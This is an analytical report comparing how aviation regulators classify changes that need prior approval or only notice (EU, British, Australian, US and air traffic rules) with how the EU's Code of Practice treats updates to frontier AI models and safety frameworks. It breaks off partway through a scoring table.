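# Which changes need a regulator's approval first: aviation's rules compared with updates to frontier AI models and safety frameworks

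## Why an approval can go out of date when something changes

Management of change is the procedure by which an organisation identifies a planned change, assesses its risks and controls them before and after making it. Airlines, aircraft designers and air traffic control providers must all have such a procedure, and some of their changes also need the regulator's approval first. Since 2025 the European Union has had a voluntary code under which developers of the most capable AI models reassess risks when they change a model or the safety policy behind it. Under that code, no update needs a regulator's approval first. Aviation's experience can help in deciding whether some updates should, to the extent that the two fields are alike.

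### What an approval rests on

A regulator approves an airline by examining a description of its aircraft, routes, managers and procedures, and judging that an airline run that way would be safe enough. If the airline later changes, the certificate stays the same, but the regulator's judgement was about the airline as it was before the change.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency that sets international aviation standards. In its Safety Management Manual, ICAO (2018) tells organisations to write a "system description" of their processes, people, facilities and dealings with outside firms, and to use it as a starting point for finding hazards. ICAO wants organisations to review this description whenever they manage a change, because any substantial change to the processes it covers may affect the baseline risk assessment. A change can also weaken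 a control that guards against some other risk. For example, an airline that moves its night maintenance to a new base may leave every aircraft as it was but lose the experienced inspector on whom an unrelated risk assessment relied.

Assumptions about use can prove wrong even when the organisation has changed nothing. ICAO counts shifts in the operating environment and emerging risks among the changes an organisation has to manage. It also asks organisations to test the assumptions they made when they approved a change.

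Small changes can each pass unnoticed while their combined effect grows large, so ICAO recommends regular reviews of the system description. A small change can also hide a larger one. *Management of change for air transport and aerial work operators* (2025), guidance from Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA), gives an example in which an employee wants to correct an outdated phone number in the airline's manual and suggests skipping the risk assessment. The head of flying operations sees that the number is changing because a new person now coordinates the crew rosters, asks about that person's induction, and learns that nobody completed it.

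### How aviation organises the problem

An operator is an organisation that flies aircraft, such as an airline. It holds a certificate from a competent authority, the regulator that certifies and oversees it. The authority may be a national body or, for some organisations, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), whose revised text has applied since 26 November 2026, sets out the international standards behind this arrangement. States must make sure that an organisation meets the requirements before it does what its certificate allows, and must then keep inspecting and auditing it.

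States must also require a safety management system (SMS) from airlines that fly internationally and from many of the organisations around them, including aircraft designers and manufacturers, maintenance firms, air traffic service providers and certified airports. An SMS is an organisation's documented arrangements for finding hazards, controlling risks, checking the results and assigning responsibility. ICAO divides it into four components:

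- safety policy, objectives and resources
- safety risk management
- safety assurance, which covers monitoring and the management of change
- safety promotion, meaning training and communication.

ICAO's standard on change requires an organisation to have a process for identifying changes that may affect the level of safety risk in its products or services, and for identifying and managing the risks that may follow. ICAO adds that these standards do not transfer the organisation's responsibilities to the state.

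Under ICAO's procedure, the organisation describes the change and the reason for it, works out whom and what it will affect, assesses the hazards, and draws up a plan with names and dates. The person with authority over the change then signs to confirm that it is safe to make. The organisation follows up after the change, with audits if necessary. It carries out all of these steps itself, and the grade of control that applies to the change determines whether the regulator also takes part.

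### Four grades of control

The grades differ in whether the regulator hears of a change and whether the organisation must wait for an answer.

| Grade | What the organisation does | When it may make the change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Applies to the regulator | After the regulator formally agrees | An Australian airline adds a new type of aircraft |
| Notification followed by a possible review | Tells the regulator in advance | After the regulator decides against a review, or reviews the change and approves it | An air traffic service provider in the EU alters its functional system (the people, procedures and equipment that together deliver the service) |
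| Notification only | Tells the regulator, before or after the change | Without waiting for consent | An Australian airline corrects a phone number in its manual |
| Internal record | Records the change and its reasons, and shows them on request | When its own manager approves | An AI developer records why a minor adjustment needs no new risk assessment |

Prior approval lets the regulator update its judgement before a change takes effect. Under the British rule, *ORO.GEN.130 Changes related to an AOC holder*, the holder of an air operator certificate (AOC) applies to the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) beforehand, so that the CAA can check that the operator still complies and amend its certificate if necessary. Regulators reserve prior approval for what the rules often call a "significant change". The definition varies between rules, and even between parts of the Australian regulations, so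 Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA) advises operators to consult the definition for their own kind of operation.

The deadline for notifying a regulator varies. An Australian operator must tell CASA of a new trading name before adopting it, but for most minor changes it may set the notification timetable in its own manual. Requirements are stricter when the regulator may review a change after being notified, because the notice must arrive early enough for the regulator to decide whether to do so. A regulator with general powers of investigation can look into any change later, but by then the change is already in service.

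Australian operators usually keep an internal record of changes as well as sending notices. CASA describes a typical register as containing a summary of each change, the names of the proposer and approver, and the approval date. If a rule requires only a record, the regulator won't learn of the change unless it asks.

In all four grades the organisation usually makes the first classification, which is an obvious weak point. An airline that wrongly treats a significant change as minor sends a notice where it should have sent an application. Aviation regulators reduce this risk by approving the classification procedure. CASA reviews an operator's change process when it approves the operator's manual, and any later alteration to that process is a significant change. The British checklist of items that need prior approval, CAA's *GM1 ORO.GEN.130(b) Changes related to an AOC holder*, likewise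 includes the operator's procedures on what to notify. An operator therefore needs approval to move a class of changes from one grade to another.

### What an AI developer can change

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and answering questions. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. Its developer first trains it on a very large amount of data, then trains it further to shape how it responds, for example by teaching it to follow instructions. This later training is called post-training. When someone uses the model, it also receives a system prompt, which is a standing set of instructions that the user often does not see.

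Developers add safeguards to keep a model from causing harm. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) gives filtering, continuous monitoring, training the model to refuse certain requests, and opening access in phases as examples. Developers can revise most of these after release. They can also connect the model to new tools or let it use more computing power on each answer, either of which can make it more capable without retraining.

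The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with systemic risk, its term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, the category currently covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations; CSET (2025) gave GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as early examples. Providers of such models must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises them. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls.

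The Act does not specify what assessing a systemic risk involves in practice. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), hereafter the Code, provides that detail. Independent experts drafted the Code, and its Safety and Security chapter concerns only models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign. On its web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and notes that xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign.

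The Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so a signatory that has followed every step could still face questions from the AI Office. CSET describes a stronger legal benefit from signing, a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume that a developer who follows the Code complies with the Act, but the Code's own wording is the safer guide.

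The two main documents are the Safety and Security Framework and the Model Report. The Framework describes how a developer assesses and limits systemic risks across its models. Under the Code, it must set out the levels of risk the developer will accept, the points at which the developer will run extra tests, who is responsible for what, and how the developer will revise the Framework. In the Model Report, the developer explains to the AI Office why it judges the risks of a particular model, or of several closely related ones, to be acceptable. The report includes the system prompt, a description of how the developer expects people to use the model, and the assumptions and uncertainties in that forecast.

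The Model Report must also list, before release, the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's justification would no longer hold. ICAO's advice to test assumptions is also meant to catch a safety case that has gone out of date, but the Model Report gives the AI Office a written list that it can later compare with events.

The AI Office approves neither document. In the Code, a "confirmed" Framework or update is one that has passed the developer's own internal process. The developer then gives the AI Office access to it, so these updates fall in the notification-only grade, even where the developer must finish a full risk assessment before releasing the change. The Framework also contains the developer's method for deciding when an update is necessary. The AI Office can read this method, but the developer doesn't need the Office's consent to use it, whereas an airline would need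 CASA's.

### Matching the two fields, and where the match fails

A Framework resembles an SMS in that both set out how an organisation finds risks, decides which to tolerate and assigns responsibility, and both cover many products or activities at once. The four components of an SMS have rough counterparts in the Code, where signatories commit to naming the people responsible for systemic risk, identifying and analysing those risks, monitoring models after release and promoting a healthy risk culture. A Framework is narrower because it deals only with systemic risks, while an SMS deals with every hazard that the organisation's services pose to aviation safety. Even so, the natural comparison for a revised Framework is an airline's change to its management system.

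The model itself is more like an aircraft design in some respects and more like an air traffic system in others. A manufacturer that changes a design affects every aircraft built to it, and other companies fly those aircraft in conditions the manufacturer does not control. A developer that updates a model also affects everyone who uses that version, including firms that have built it into their products. An air traffic system stays in service while its provider modifies it, and its safety depends on how people, procedures and equipment work together. Much the same is true of a model with its system prompt, tools and safeguards. The Code reflects this in stating that risk assessment should cover the surrounding software and the computing power available to the model in use.

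The AI rules have no equivalent of the operator's certificate. Instead, the developer's own justification goes out of date, along with whatever understanding the AI Office has formed from reading it. Lawmakers could remove this difference, since it lies in the rules. Two other differences lie in the technology and limit how far aviation's rules can apply to AI.

A description of a change reveals less about its effects when the change is to an AI model. An inspector can tell a good deal from "new aircraft type" or "new base" about which procedures, crews and risks to examine. An assessor can tell much less from "further post-training", so the developer has to test the model to find out what the training did, and the tests can miss things. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers must set safety margins wide enough to allow for capabilities that emerge after the assessment and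 for tests that fail to bring out all that a model can do. This is only indirect support, since it shows that the drafters expected assessments to be incomplete but does not measure how often a small update has a large effect. CASA warns that any change in aviation may have unintended consequences too, so the difference is one of degree. It still matters for classification, because a rule that sorts changes by their description works only as well as the description predicts the result.

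The other is pace. An aircraft design can stay in production for decades, whereas developers update and replace their models within months. Under the Code, developers must normally give the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, but they may skip it if a more capable model is less than a month from release. A three-month approval would be a modest delay for an airliner design but could use up much of a model's time at the frontier. The contrast is weaker for organisations than for designs, since ICAO observes that most aviation service providers also change regularly or even continuously. Aviation regulators handle this many changes by requiring prior approval for only a minority of them, and an AI regulator with the same power would have to be at least as selective.

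## Sorting an airline's changes into those that need approval and those that need notice

Airlines in the EU and Britain follow nearly identical versions of one rule, ORO.GEN.130, which sorts changes by the part of the airline they affect. A small change to the safety policy can therefore need approval, while a major overhaul of how staff report hazards may need only notice. Australian airlines must also judge a change's effect on safety. In the United States, airlines need approval mainly for changes to one document that the regulator issues with their certificate.

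### Four questions under the European rule

Under the text the CAA publishes for Britain, an operator needs prior approval for any change affecting the scope of its certificate or its operations specifications, the schedule that sets out what the certificate allows. The operations specifications form in EASA's *Draft Annex to draft Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) …/…* has entries for the aircraft model, the type of operation (passengers, cargo or other), the area of operation and any special limitations. It also lists specific approvals, such as those for carrying dangerous goods or landing in low visibility. An airline has to apply for approval before it flies a model or serves an area that isn't on its form.

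Changes to two elements of the management system also need prior approval. The first is the operator's lines of responsibility and accountability (ORO.GEN.200(a)(1)), which lead up to the accountable manager, the executive who answers for the whole organisation. The second is the safety policy (ORO.GEN.200(a)(2)), which states the operator's overall approach to safety. Later parts of the same rule cover risk assessment, safety training, documentation and internal compliance checks, as the headings in EASA's *GM3 ORO.GEN.200(a)(3) Management system* show, but ORO.GEN.130 does not list these among the elements whose changes need prior approval. A plausible reason is that the authority wants to agree who is answerable and what they have committed to, and can then check their working methods by audit.

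Other aviation rules also contain approval requirements, and an operator must follow the same application procedure for those. The CAA's checklist, which it calls non-exhaustive, includes leasing agreements, flight crew training programmes, fuel schemes and the method for setting minimum flight altitudes. It also includes the minimum equipment list, which shows what may be out of order when an aircraft departs. The CAA adds to the checklist from time to time, and in October 2025 it added helicopter refuelling with the rotors turning.

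Someone classifying a change can therefore ask four questions:

1. Does it affect the scope of the certificate or the operations specifications?
2. Does it affect the lines of accountability or the safety policy?
3. Does any other aviation rule require approval for it?
4. Does it alter the operator's own procedure for handling lesser changes?

If any answer is yes, the operator applies for approval and waits for it. Otherwise it manages the change itself and notifies the authority, following a procedure that the authority has approved.

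The British and EU versions differ little. When Britain left the EU's aviation system, it kept ORO.GEN.130 and replaced "competent authority" with "CAA" throughout. EASA's draft would leave the EU's list of changes needing approval unchanged and update the paragraph on applications, which still refers to a 2008 aviation law that the EU has since replaced.

However, the draft paragraph omits three sentences that remain in the British text, on supplying documents, waiting for formal approval and obeying conditions in the meantime. Read literally, the draft would delete them from the EU rule. This may be a drafting slip, because operators would still have to "apply for and obtain an approval". Norway's aviation authority was taking comments on EASA's wider revision of the air operations rules until 10 April 2026, before the European Commission dealt with it (Luftfartstilsynet, 2026).

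### Applying, and operating in the meantime

The CAA's *AMC1 ORO.GEN.130 Changes related to an AOC holder* contains guidance on time limits for British operators. An operator should apply at least 30 days before a change that amends its certificate. It should give at least 20 days' notice before replacing its safety manager or a nominated person (a manager in charge of an area such as flight operations or crew training). It should notify the CAA of an unforeseen change, such as a sudden resignation, at the earliest opportunity. The periods vary by type of organisation. EASA's *ORA.GEN.105 Competent authority*, which covers organisations that train pilots, also has a 30-day period for applications, but only 10 days' notice for a nominated person.

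These limits apply only to the applicant. The authority does not have to decide by the planned date, so an airline that applies 30 days ahead may still have to postpone the change.

The applicant must supply any relevant documentation, such as the manual pages it wants to amend. Under EASA's current guidance, it submits its safety risk assessment only "upon request". EASA's *Annex x to ED Decision 2026/XXX/R* (2026), a draft revision of that guidance, would remove those two words, so every application would include the assessment.

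Another rule, ARO.GEN.330, tells the authority what to do with the application. It must verify that the operator would still comply with the requirements. EASA's draft guidance spells out how:

- The authority assesses how the operator managed the change, including its safety risk assessment.
- It audits the operator, but only as far as the change extends, with interviews and inspections on site if necessary.
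- If a new aircraft type significantly affects the scope of operations, as when an aeroplane operator adds a helicopter, the authority requires a demonstration flight or inspects a flight at the earliest opportunity.

The operator flies a demonstration flight as if it were a commercial one. The alternative is an inspection of an actual flight, which may take place after the authority has granted the approval and so need not delay the change. Once satisfied, the authority approves the change in writing.

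During the change, the operator must obey any conditions the authority sets. For example, the authority could limit a new aircraft type to certain routes until crews have gained experience. If an operator makes a change without the approval it needs, ARO.GEN.330 requires the authority to suspend, limit or revoke its certificate.

Under the draft guidance, authorities should also keep monitoring an operator after approving a major change. If the change significantly affects the scope of operations, inspectors should concentrate for the first few months on the operator's procedures, facilities, equipment, management system and control of flights.

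### The approved procedure for lesser changes

An airline submits its procedure for lesser changes when it first applies for a certificate. EASA's *FAQ n.19140* (2014) explains that the authority and the organisation may agree at that stage on a more specific range of changes that need no approval, within the limits of the rules. Agreeing in advance saves them from arguing over each routine change later.

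EASA gives examples for training organisations, whose rule on changes has the same structure as the one for airlines. These organisations need only notify the regulator of changes to their list of instructors, their medical equipment, the technical staff who look after their flight simulators, or the timing of preventive maintenance. They need approval to change their name, premises, scope of activities or accountable manager.

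Airlines in Europe must usually give notice of a change before making it. If a notifiable change alters the operations manual, the airline must send the intended amendment to the authority before it takes effect. However, the airline may put urgent safety amendments into effect immediately, provided that it has already applied for any approval they need.

According to EASA's guidance, the authority should acknowledge a notified amendment in writing within 10 working days. The acknowledgement confirms receipt, and the operator does not have to wait for it. The authority must still verify that the notified change complies with the rules, whereas in air traffic services it chooses which notified changes to review.

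### Airworthiness management organisations

Airlines rely on a continuing airworthiness management organisation, often a department of the airline itself, to plan maintenance and keep track of each aircraft's condition. The rule for these organisations, in the CAA's *CAMO.A.130 Changes to the organisation*, has the same basic structure as the one for airlines. They need prior approval for changes to:

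- the scope of the certificate or the terms of approval
- certain nominated personnel
- the reporting lines between those people and the accountable manager
- the procedure for changes that do not need approval.

This list is easier to apply than the airline rule because it names the posts and reporting lines, while an airline has to work out whether a change affects an "element" of its management system. It also includes the change procedure, which the CAA covers for airlines in a separate checklist. But the list does not mention the safety policy, so an airline and its maintenance planners could make the same edit to a shared policy and need to apply for approval only under the airline's certificate.

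### Australia's test of safety effect

Australian airlines need prior approval for a "significant change", which regulation 119.020 of the Civil Aviation Safety Regulations defines in three parts. Paragraph (a) lists changes that are always significant: changes to the main operating base, the key personnel and their authorised stand-ins, formal reporting lines, the change process, the kinds of operation, and the areas or routes, as well as certain changes of aircraft. Paragraph (c) adds any change for which another regulation requires approval. Under paragraph (b), any other change is significant if it does not maintain or improve aviation safety, or is not likely to.

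According to CASA's guidance on managing change, whether a change needs approval sometimes depends on how the airline's manual describes its operations. If the manual lists individual routes, the airline needs approval for each new one, but if it describes an area, the airline can usually start a new route inside that area without approval. CASA accepts the broader description if the manual also sets out how the airline will prepare for a new destination, so in effect it reviews the method once instead of reviewing every route.

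The safety-effect test can catch a harmful change that is not on any list. For example, CASA says that changing an outside service provider could fail to maintain safety. The operator applies the test to its own plans. CASA recommends that the operator record its reasoning, because otherwise it could not prove that it had followed its procedure. Operators may also write a standing risk assessment for a frequent kind of change, but they must be able to show each time that its assumptions hold.

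CASA's example of a growing airline shows that the need for approval can depend on the operator's judgement. A small company flies one King Air, a twin-engined turboprop, to a mine twice a week. It plans to add a second aircraft of the same model, hire 12 people and make 12 flights a week. The base, area, kinds of operation and key personnel stay the same, so nothing on the list applies. The chief executive, who also heads flying operations and training and checking, sees that procedures written for two pilots will no longer work and has the manual revised before the expansion begins. Because the revision comes first, CASA treats the sixfold increase in flights as a non-significant change. If the revision is late, the expansion becomes significant and needs approval.

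The operator in this example judges the change after taking its own precautions into account. That is reasonable if the precautions work, but the regulator has no chance to test them beforehand. Developers of AI models would be tempted to do the same under any rule that let them classify an update by the risk remaining after their safeguards.

The list has become less strict about aircraft. It originally covered any change in the types or models an operator used, except ceasing to use one. Operators found this "too restrictive and burdensome" before the rule took effect, according to CASA's *Proposed flight operations miscellaneous amendments* (2026), a consultation that closed on 6 May 2026. CASA agreed and issued an exemption that substituted narrower criteria. The 2026 proposal would move those criteria unchanged into regulation 119.020.

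The narrower criteria depend largely on what pilots must learn. Moving from a Boeing 737-400 to a 737-800 is significant because pilots need training in the differences. Moving from a Cessna 404 to a King Air 90 is also significant, because pilots must complete training and a flight review for that type. Adding an Airbus A321 to a fleet of A320s is not significant. Replacing a Cessna 310 with a Cessna 404 is not significant either, since a pilot can fly both with the same general rating for multi-engine aeroplanes.

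### The American division

American airlines must analyse the hazards of many changes that they can make without prior approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Part 5 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires an airline to apply safety risk management when it introduces a new system, revises an existing one or develops an operational procedure. The airline must analyse the system, identify hazards, assess the risk and design controls. These duties do not in themselves require the airline to get the FAA's approval before making the change.

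An airline mainly needs approval to change its operations specifications, which for a large airline include the aircraft types it may use. Under section 119.51 of the same title, an airline normally applies to amend them at least 15 days ahead. It must apply 90 days ahead for some larger changes, such as a merger, a new kind of operation or the first use of an aircraft not yet proven in airline service. Other FAA rules require approval of particular programmes, including pilot training.

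American rules on personnel changes differ from those in Europe and Australia. Section 119.65 requires a large airline to notify the FAA within 10 days of replacing its director of safety. An American airline can also revise its safety policy without prior approval, although Part 5 requires its accountable executive to sign the policy.

### Five changes classified

The table applies the European and Australian rules to five changes. It assumes that each change happens alone, which in practice is often untrue.

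| Change | EU or British airline | Australian airline |
|---|---|---|
| New accountable manager | Prior approval | Prior approval for a new chief executive, unless the manual already names that person as a stand-in |
| New safety manager | Notification, unless the accountable manager holds the post | Prior approval, with the same exception for a named stand-in |
| New aircraft type | Prior approval | Prior approval if it meets the narrower criteria, which largely follow pilot training |
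| Rewritten safety policy | Prior approval | Notification if the new policy maintains or improves safety |
| Revised hazard-reporting form | Notification | Notification if the new form maintains or improves safety |

Surprisingly, EASA said in 2014 that an airline did not need prior approval to replace its safety manager. It reasoned that the binding rules did not require an airline to have one, since appointing a safety manager was only one way of meeting a broader duty. This reasoning rests on the post's legal status, not on how much a poor appointment could harm safety. A European airline would need approval, however, if it also changed the safety manager's place in the lines of accountability. In Australia, the safety manager is one of the key personnel, so CASA examines the candidate first.

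The European form is stricter about new aircraft than the Australian criteria. The form records the make, model and series, so an airline with only A320s would probably have to amend its operations specifications before flying an A321, whereas an Australian airline could do so by only notifying CASA. Adding another aircraft of a model already on the form is easier, because the operator may list registration marks in its operations manual instead of on the form, and the specifications then only refer to the relevant page.

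The European rule does not exempt small changes of substance to an airline's safety policy, although a spelling correction arguably affects nothing. An airline would need approval to replace a promise not to punish honest mistakes with a vaguer sentence, even if the rest of the policy stayed the same.

The hazard-reporting form belongs to risk management, which is outside the European list, so a new layout or an extra box requires only notice. If the new form also sends reports to a different manager, it may need approval, because that could alter the lines of responsibility. If the form no longer lets staff report anonymously, and they are likely to file fewer reports as a result, a European airline would still only have to notify the authority, which could object afterwards. In Australia the same change would probably fail the safety-effect test and need approval.

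### How a misclassified change comes to light

If an airline only gives notice of a change that needed approval, the authority may notice the error when it reads the notification. Under EASA's guidance, organisations send in every amendment to their management system documents, including those that need no approval, so the authority can spot a new reporting line in what the airline calls an editorial revision. This works less well where notice comes late. CASA observes that a notification "can occur well after the change has been implemented", and by then the airline may have been operating with the unapproved change for months.

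The regulator may also discover a misclassified change when it assesses a related application. In another of CASA's worked examples, an airline creates the post of flight operations manager, reporting to the head of flying operations, and classifies the change as non-significant. The safety manager then resigns, and the airline applies to have the flight operations manager do both jobs. CASA's assessors find that creating the flight operations post was itself a significant change because it altered the organisation structure.

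The regulator rejects the application because the candidate has no relevant experience and the airline has no record of following its change process. The airline has also overlooked a conflict of interest, since the safety manager might have to investigate their own boss. The example was invented for teaching, but it shows how misclassifying one change can hide a problem that becomes obvious with the next.

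Audits provide a further check. EASA's guidance requires an airline's internal auditors to be independent of the work they examine. These auditors can compare the record of changes with the approved procedure. The authority also audits the airline, normally completing a cycle within 24 months. Under EASA's draft rules, it may extend the cycle to 36 months only if, among other conditions, the organisation has continuously shown "full control over all changes". An airline therefore has a reason to classify changes carefully, since a mistake could bring more frequent inspections.

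Under the same draft, if a breach could lower safety, the authority gives the operator an initial period of up to three months to correct it. If a significant breach lowers safety or seriously endangers a flight, the authority must immediately prohibit or limit the activities concerned. In Australia, an operator commits an offence if it makes a change without following its documented process, even if the change is harmless.

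### Weak checks and the burden of approval

In explaining its 2026 draft guidance, EASA reports that its inspections of national authorities found "numerous non-compliances" in which operators had not carried out the required management of change. The authorities had approved the changes without requesting or assessing that work. EASA attributes part of the problem to its own guidance, in which the phrase "upon request" implied that an authority did not need to see the risk assessment every time.

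EASA also found that authorities had approved new aircraft types without a demonstration flight or an in-flight inspection, even where the new operation differed greatly from the old. These checks had often revealed breaches, some relevant to safety, that a ground audit could not detect. Inspectors later found similar breaches at airlines where the authority had skipped them.

These findings are credible because EASA is criticising the system it oversees and describes the feedback as repeated. But it gives no totals, so the share of approvals with these faults is unknown, and it does not link the faults to accidents. The findings do show that an airline can get prior approval without the regulator examining how the airline managed the risk. EASA proposes giving authorities two years to adapt their procedures to the new guidance, which suggests it expects the extra checks to take some work.

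There is less evidence about delay. CASA's account of the complaints about its original aircraft rule includes no waiting times. Cost may also influence how operators classify changes. CASA charges for assessing a significant change but not for a notification. However, an operator pays administrative costs if it needs a new certificate.

A delay in approval can be most serious when a key person leaves suddenly. CASA describes an airline that replaces its head of flying operations, Sally, with Bill, and removes her from its manual instead of naming her as a stand-in. Bill soon resigns, and the airline must stop flying until CASA approves Sally's return, even though she held the post until recently.

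Naming a stand-in in advance avoids this. An approved stand-in can take over at once, and according to CASA's *Australian air transport operators* (2021), an acting appointment of up to 35 days is not a significant change. If the stand-in moves into the post permanently, the airline has seven days to apply for approval and can keep flying in the meantime. Companies doing aerial work, such as surveying or carrying external loads, may also appoint a stand-in whom CASA has not already approved, provided that they apply within three days.

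## Deciding which notified air traffic control changes to examine

In the EU, the authority decides case by case which changes to an air traffic service provider's functional system to examine before they enter service, whereas airlines can look up most of the changes that need approval in a fixed list. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/373* sets the rules for air traffic services and has applied to most providers since 2 January 2020. It covers air traffic control and the services that support it, such as navigation signals, weather reports and aeronautical data. Changes to a provider's certificate or management system come under a separate rule similar to the one for airlines.

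### From notice to approval

The procedure has four steps:

1. The provider notifies the authority of the planned change (ATM/ANS.OR.A.045).
2. The authority decides whether to review the provider's safety argument for the change (ATM/ANS.AR.C.035).
3. In a review, the authority assesses the argument and either approves it, with conditions if necessary, or rejects it and explains why (ATM/ANS.AR.C.040).
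4. The provider puts the change into service. If the authority selected the change for review, the provider must first have its approval of the argument (ATM/ANS.OR.A.045 again).

Every change needs an argument, including those the authority never reviews. EASA's *Comment-Response Document 2014-13* (2015), which records the consultation on these rules, describes an argument as a claim supported by a body of evidence. An air traffic control provider has to argue that the change will not bring an unacceptable risk into its service. Suppliers of data or navigation signals have to argue instead that their service will behave as they have specified.

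Besides notifying the authority of a change, the provider must give it any further information it requests for its decision and inform other service providers that the change affects, according to EUROCONTROL's *Notification* (2019). EUROCONTROL is the intergovernmental body that coordinates air traffic across Europe. The provider may also introduce a change in stages, but only the parts whose argument the authority has approved may enter service, according to Transport Malta's *Procedures for the Notification of Changes to the Functional System*.

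Under ATM/ANS.AR.C.030, the authority must already have approved the provider's procedures for managing changes. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Guidance Material (GM) to Part-ATM/ANS.AR* (2017) sets out what authorities should check. The procedures should cover the whole life of a change, assign responsibilities, and forbid staff to put a selected change into service before the authority approves it. They can also cover emergencies. If volcanic ash closes part of the airspace, for example, a provider may have to act before the authority can reply, so the two can agree in advance how the provider will act.

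EASA is the authority for providers that work across Europe. *Criteria for the Oversight of ATM/ANS Organisations* (Fumagalli, 2019), a master's thesis based on a placement there, describes how EASA's experts reviewed changes under the previous rules. They agreed with the provider which requirements applied and what evidence would show that the provider met them. They then read the documents and sometimes visited the site to audit the work or watch tests. After the provider answered their comments and resubmitted its evidence, EASA accepted the change, accepted it with limits or conditions, or refused it.

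Auditors can still examine a change that the regulator did not review. According to EASA, they should check that the provider followed its approved procedures and is monitoring the change against the criteria in its argument. If monitoring shows that the argument was wrong, the provider should revise it or change the system again.

### The selection test

Under ATM/ANS.AR.C.035(b), the authority must review a change if the combination of these two factors is significant:

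- the likelihood that the argument will be complex or unfamiliar to the provider
- the severity of the possible consequences of the change.

The likelihood in this test concerns the provider's argument, not directly the chance of an accident. The argument has to address that chance, but the provider has often not written it at this stage, so the authority looks for signs that the provider may get it wrong. EASA names the novelty of the change and the provider's capabilities, including how well its safety management system works. The authority may therefore decide differently for two providers making the same change.

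The Regulation does not define "significant". It requires each authority to use specific, valid and documented criteria, and the authority may add others based on risk. EASA's guidance suggests a chart of likelihood against severity, with a line beyond which the authority reviews the change.

Suppose an authority rates each change from 1 to 5 for unfamiliarity and for severity, adds the two ratings, and reviews any change that totals 7 or more. A provider's first use of remote cameras to control an airfield might rate 5 for unfamiliarity and 4 for severity, for a total of 9. A provider's tenth replacement of its radar displays might rate 1 and 5, for a total of 6, so the authority would not review it. Adding the ratings makes sense if each step on a scale stands for the same multiple, such as ten times as likely or ten times as harmful. The total then ranks changes by likelihood multiplied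 by harm.

The radar displays go unreviewed even though their failure could be catastrophic. EASA suggests that authorities may want to review every change of very high potential severity, however familiar it is, because people often misjudge low probabilities when they have little information, and the same misjudgement does more harm when the possible loss is greater. An authority may leave out changes of minor severity, but EASA advises it to keep the option of reviewing them in case the provider has underestimated the severity.

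An authority may also decide not to examine routine changes if the provider has consistently assessed and carried out similar changes safely. Romania's authority, AACR, puts routine changes in a separate category. Providers must notify AACR of these changes, but it does not examine them.

### What the new test replaced

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1315/2007* (2007) had a simpler test. Under Article 9, the authority had to review a change if the provider's assessment put the potential effects in severity class 1 or 2, or if the change required new aviation standards. Class 1 meant an accident, class 2 a serious incident, and class 5, the lowest, no immediate effect on safety. The authority could also review other changes. A 2011 regulation kept both triggers, which remained in force until the present rules replaced them.

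The old test needed a severity scale that everyone shared, but providers used many different ones. Fumagalli recounts that EASA tried several times to standardise them before concluding in 2014 that no universally acceptable scale was feasible. The present Regulation has no common scale.

The switch lets authorities concentrate on changes that a provider is likely to assess badly, including those of moderate severity. In the records Fumagalli studied, severity made a review compulsory only four times, while EASA's experts chose to review another 43 changes. Those records come from bodies that do not control aircraft, so compulsory reviews may have been more common at national authorities. Even so, the records suggest that the old test decided only a small share of cases and that the new one mainly gives a legal basis to judgements that experts were already making.

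The disadvantage is that a provider may not be able to predict whether its change will be reviewed, because each authority now sets its own threshold. Previously, a change's severity class determined whether a review was compulsory. But the provider assigned that class, and could avoid a compulsory review by choosing class 3 instead of class 2.

The new test was among the most contentious parts of a consultation that drew 1,277 comments from 42 organisations and individuals, including 17 air navigation service providers and 15 national authorities. The draft had referred to the likelihood of an "unsound" argument. Many respondents found the word subjective and thought it implied that providers would do their work badly. EASA denied any such intent but replaced the word with "complex" and "unfamiliar". An authority can judge these qualities before it has an argument to read, but they are only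 indirect signs of error, because a provider can also make mistakes in a simple, familiar argument.

EUROCONTROL's safety team wanted the selection criteria moved from the law into guidance. It also warned that providers might have to revise their safety management systems substantially without making their services safer. EASA kept the criteria in the law because otherwise an authority could use any criteria it liked and there would be "little point in having the rule". That is a good reason for having a legal test, but the Regulation doesn't define "significant", so authorities still have a lot of freedom.

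Several respondents objected to a duty to make each review proportionate to the risk of the change. The 2007 rule had included such a duty, but the draft gave no guidance on how to measure the risk or adjust the review to it. EASA followed the research, found no usable result and dropped the duty. The Regulation therefore has a test for deciding whether to review a change, but no test for how thorough the review should be.

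Many respondents also feared that replacing the earlier rules' "accept" with "approve" would shift responsibility from the provider to the authority. EASA replied that the authority's responsibility was the same under either word, and chose "approve" because it was clearer in law.

### Scoring EASA's past decisions

Fumagalli tried to turn EASA's expert judgements into a repeatable method. EASA had no proof that its experts were judging changes consistently, and its internal guide offered mainly a list of questions. Fumagalli read providers' notifications and the experts' reasons for reviewing or not reviewing each change, and derived seven criteria from them. Each criterion is scored 0, 1 or 2 and has equal weight, so the maximum total is 14. A total of 0 to 4 means the change probably needs no review, 5 to 8 a limited review, and 9 to 14 a more extensive one.

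The table applies his criteria to an invented case in which a provider rewrites the internal code of its radar-processing software without changing what controllers see.

| Criterion | What scores 2 | The radar software | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of potential effects | Class 3, a major incident such as a near collision | A fault could lead to a near collision | 2 |
| Novelty and past problems | A new function or technology, or unresolved problems with earlier safety measures | The provider has done this only once before | 1 |
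| Scope | The whole system, including its users | A few connected systems | 1 |
| Architecture | A redesign throughout | No change to the hardware | 0 |
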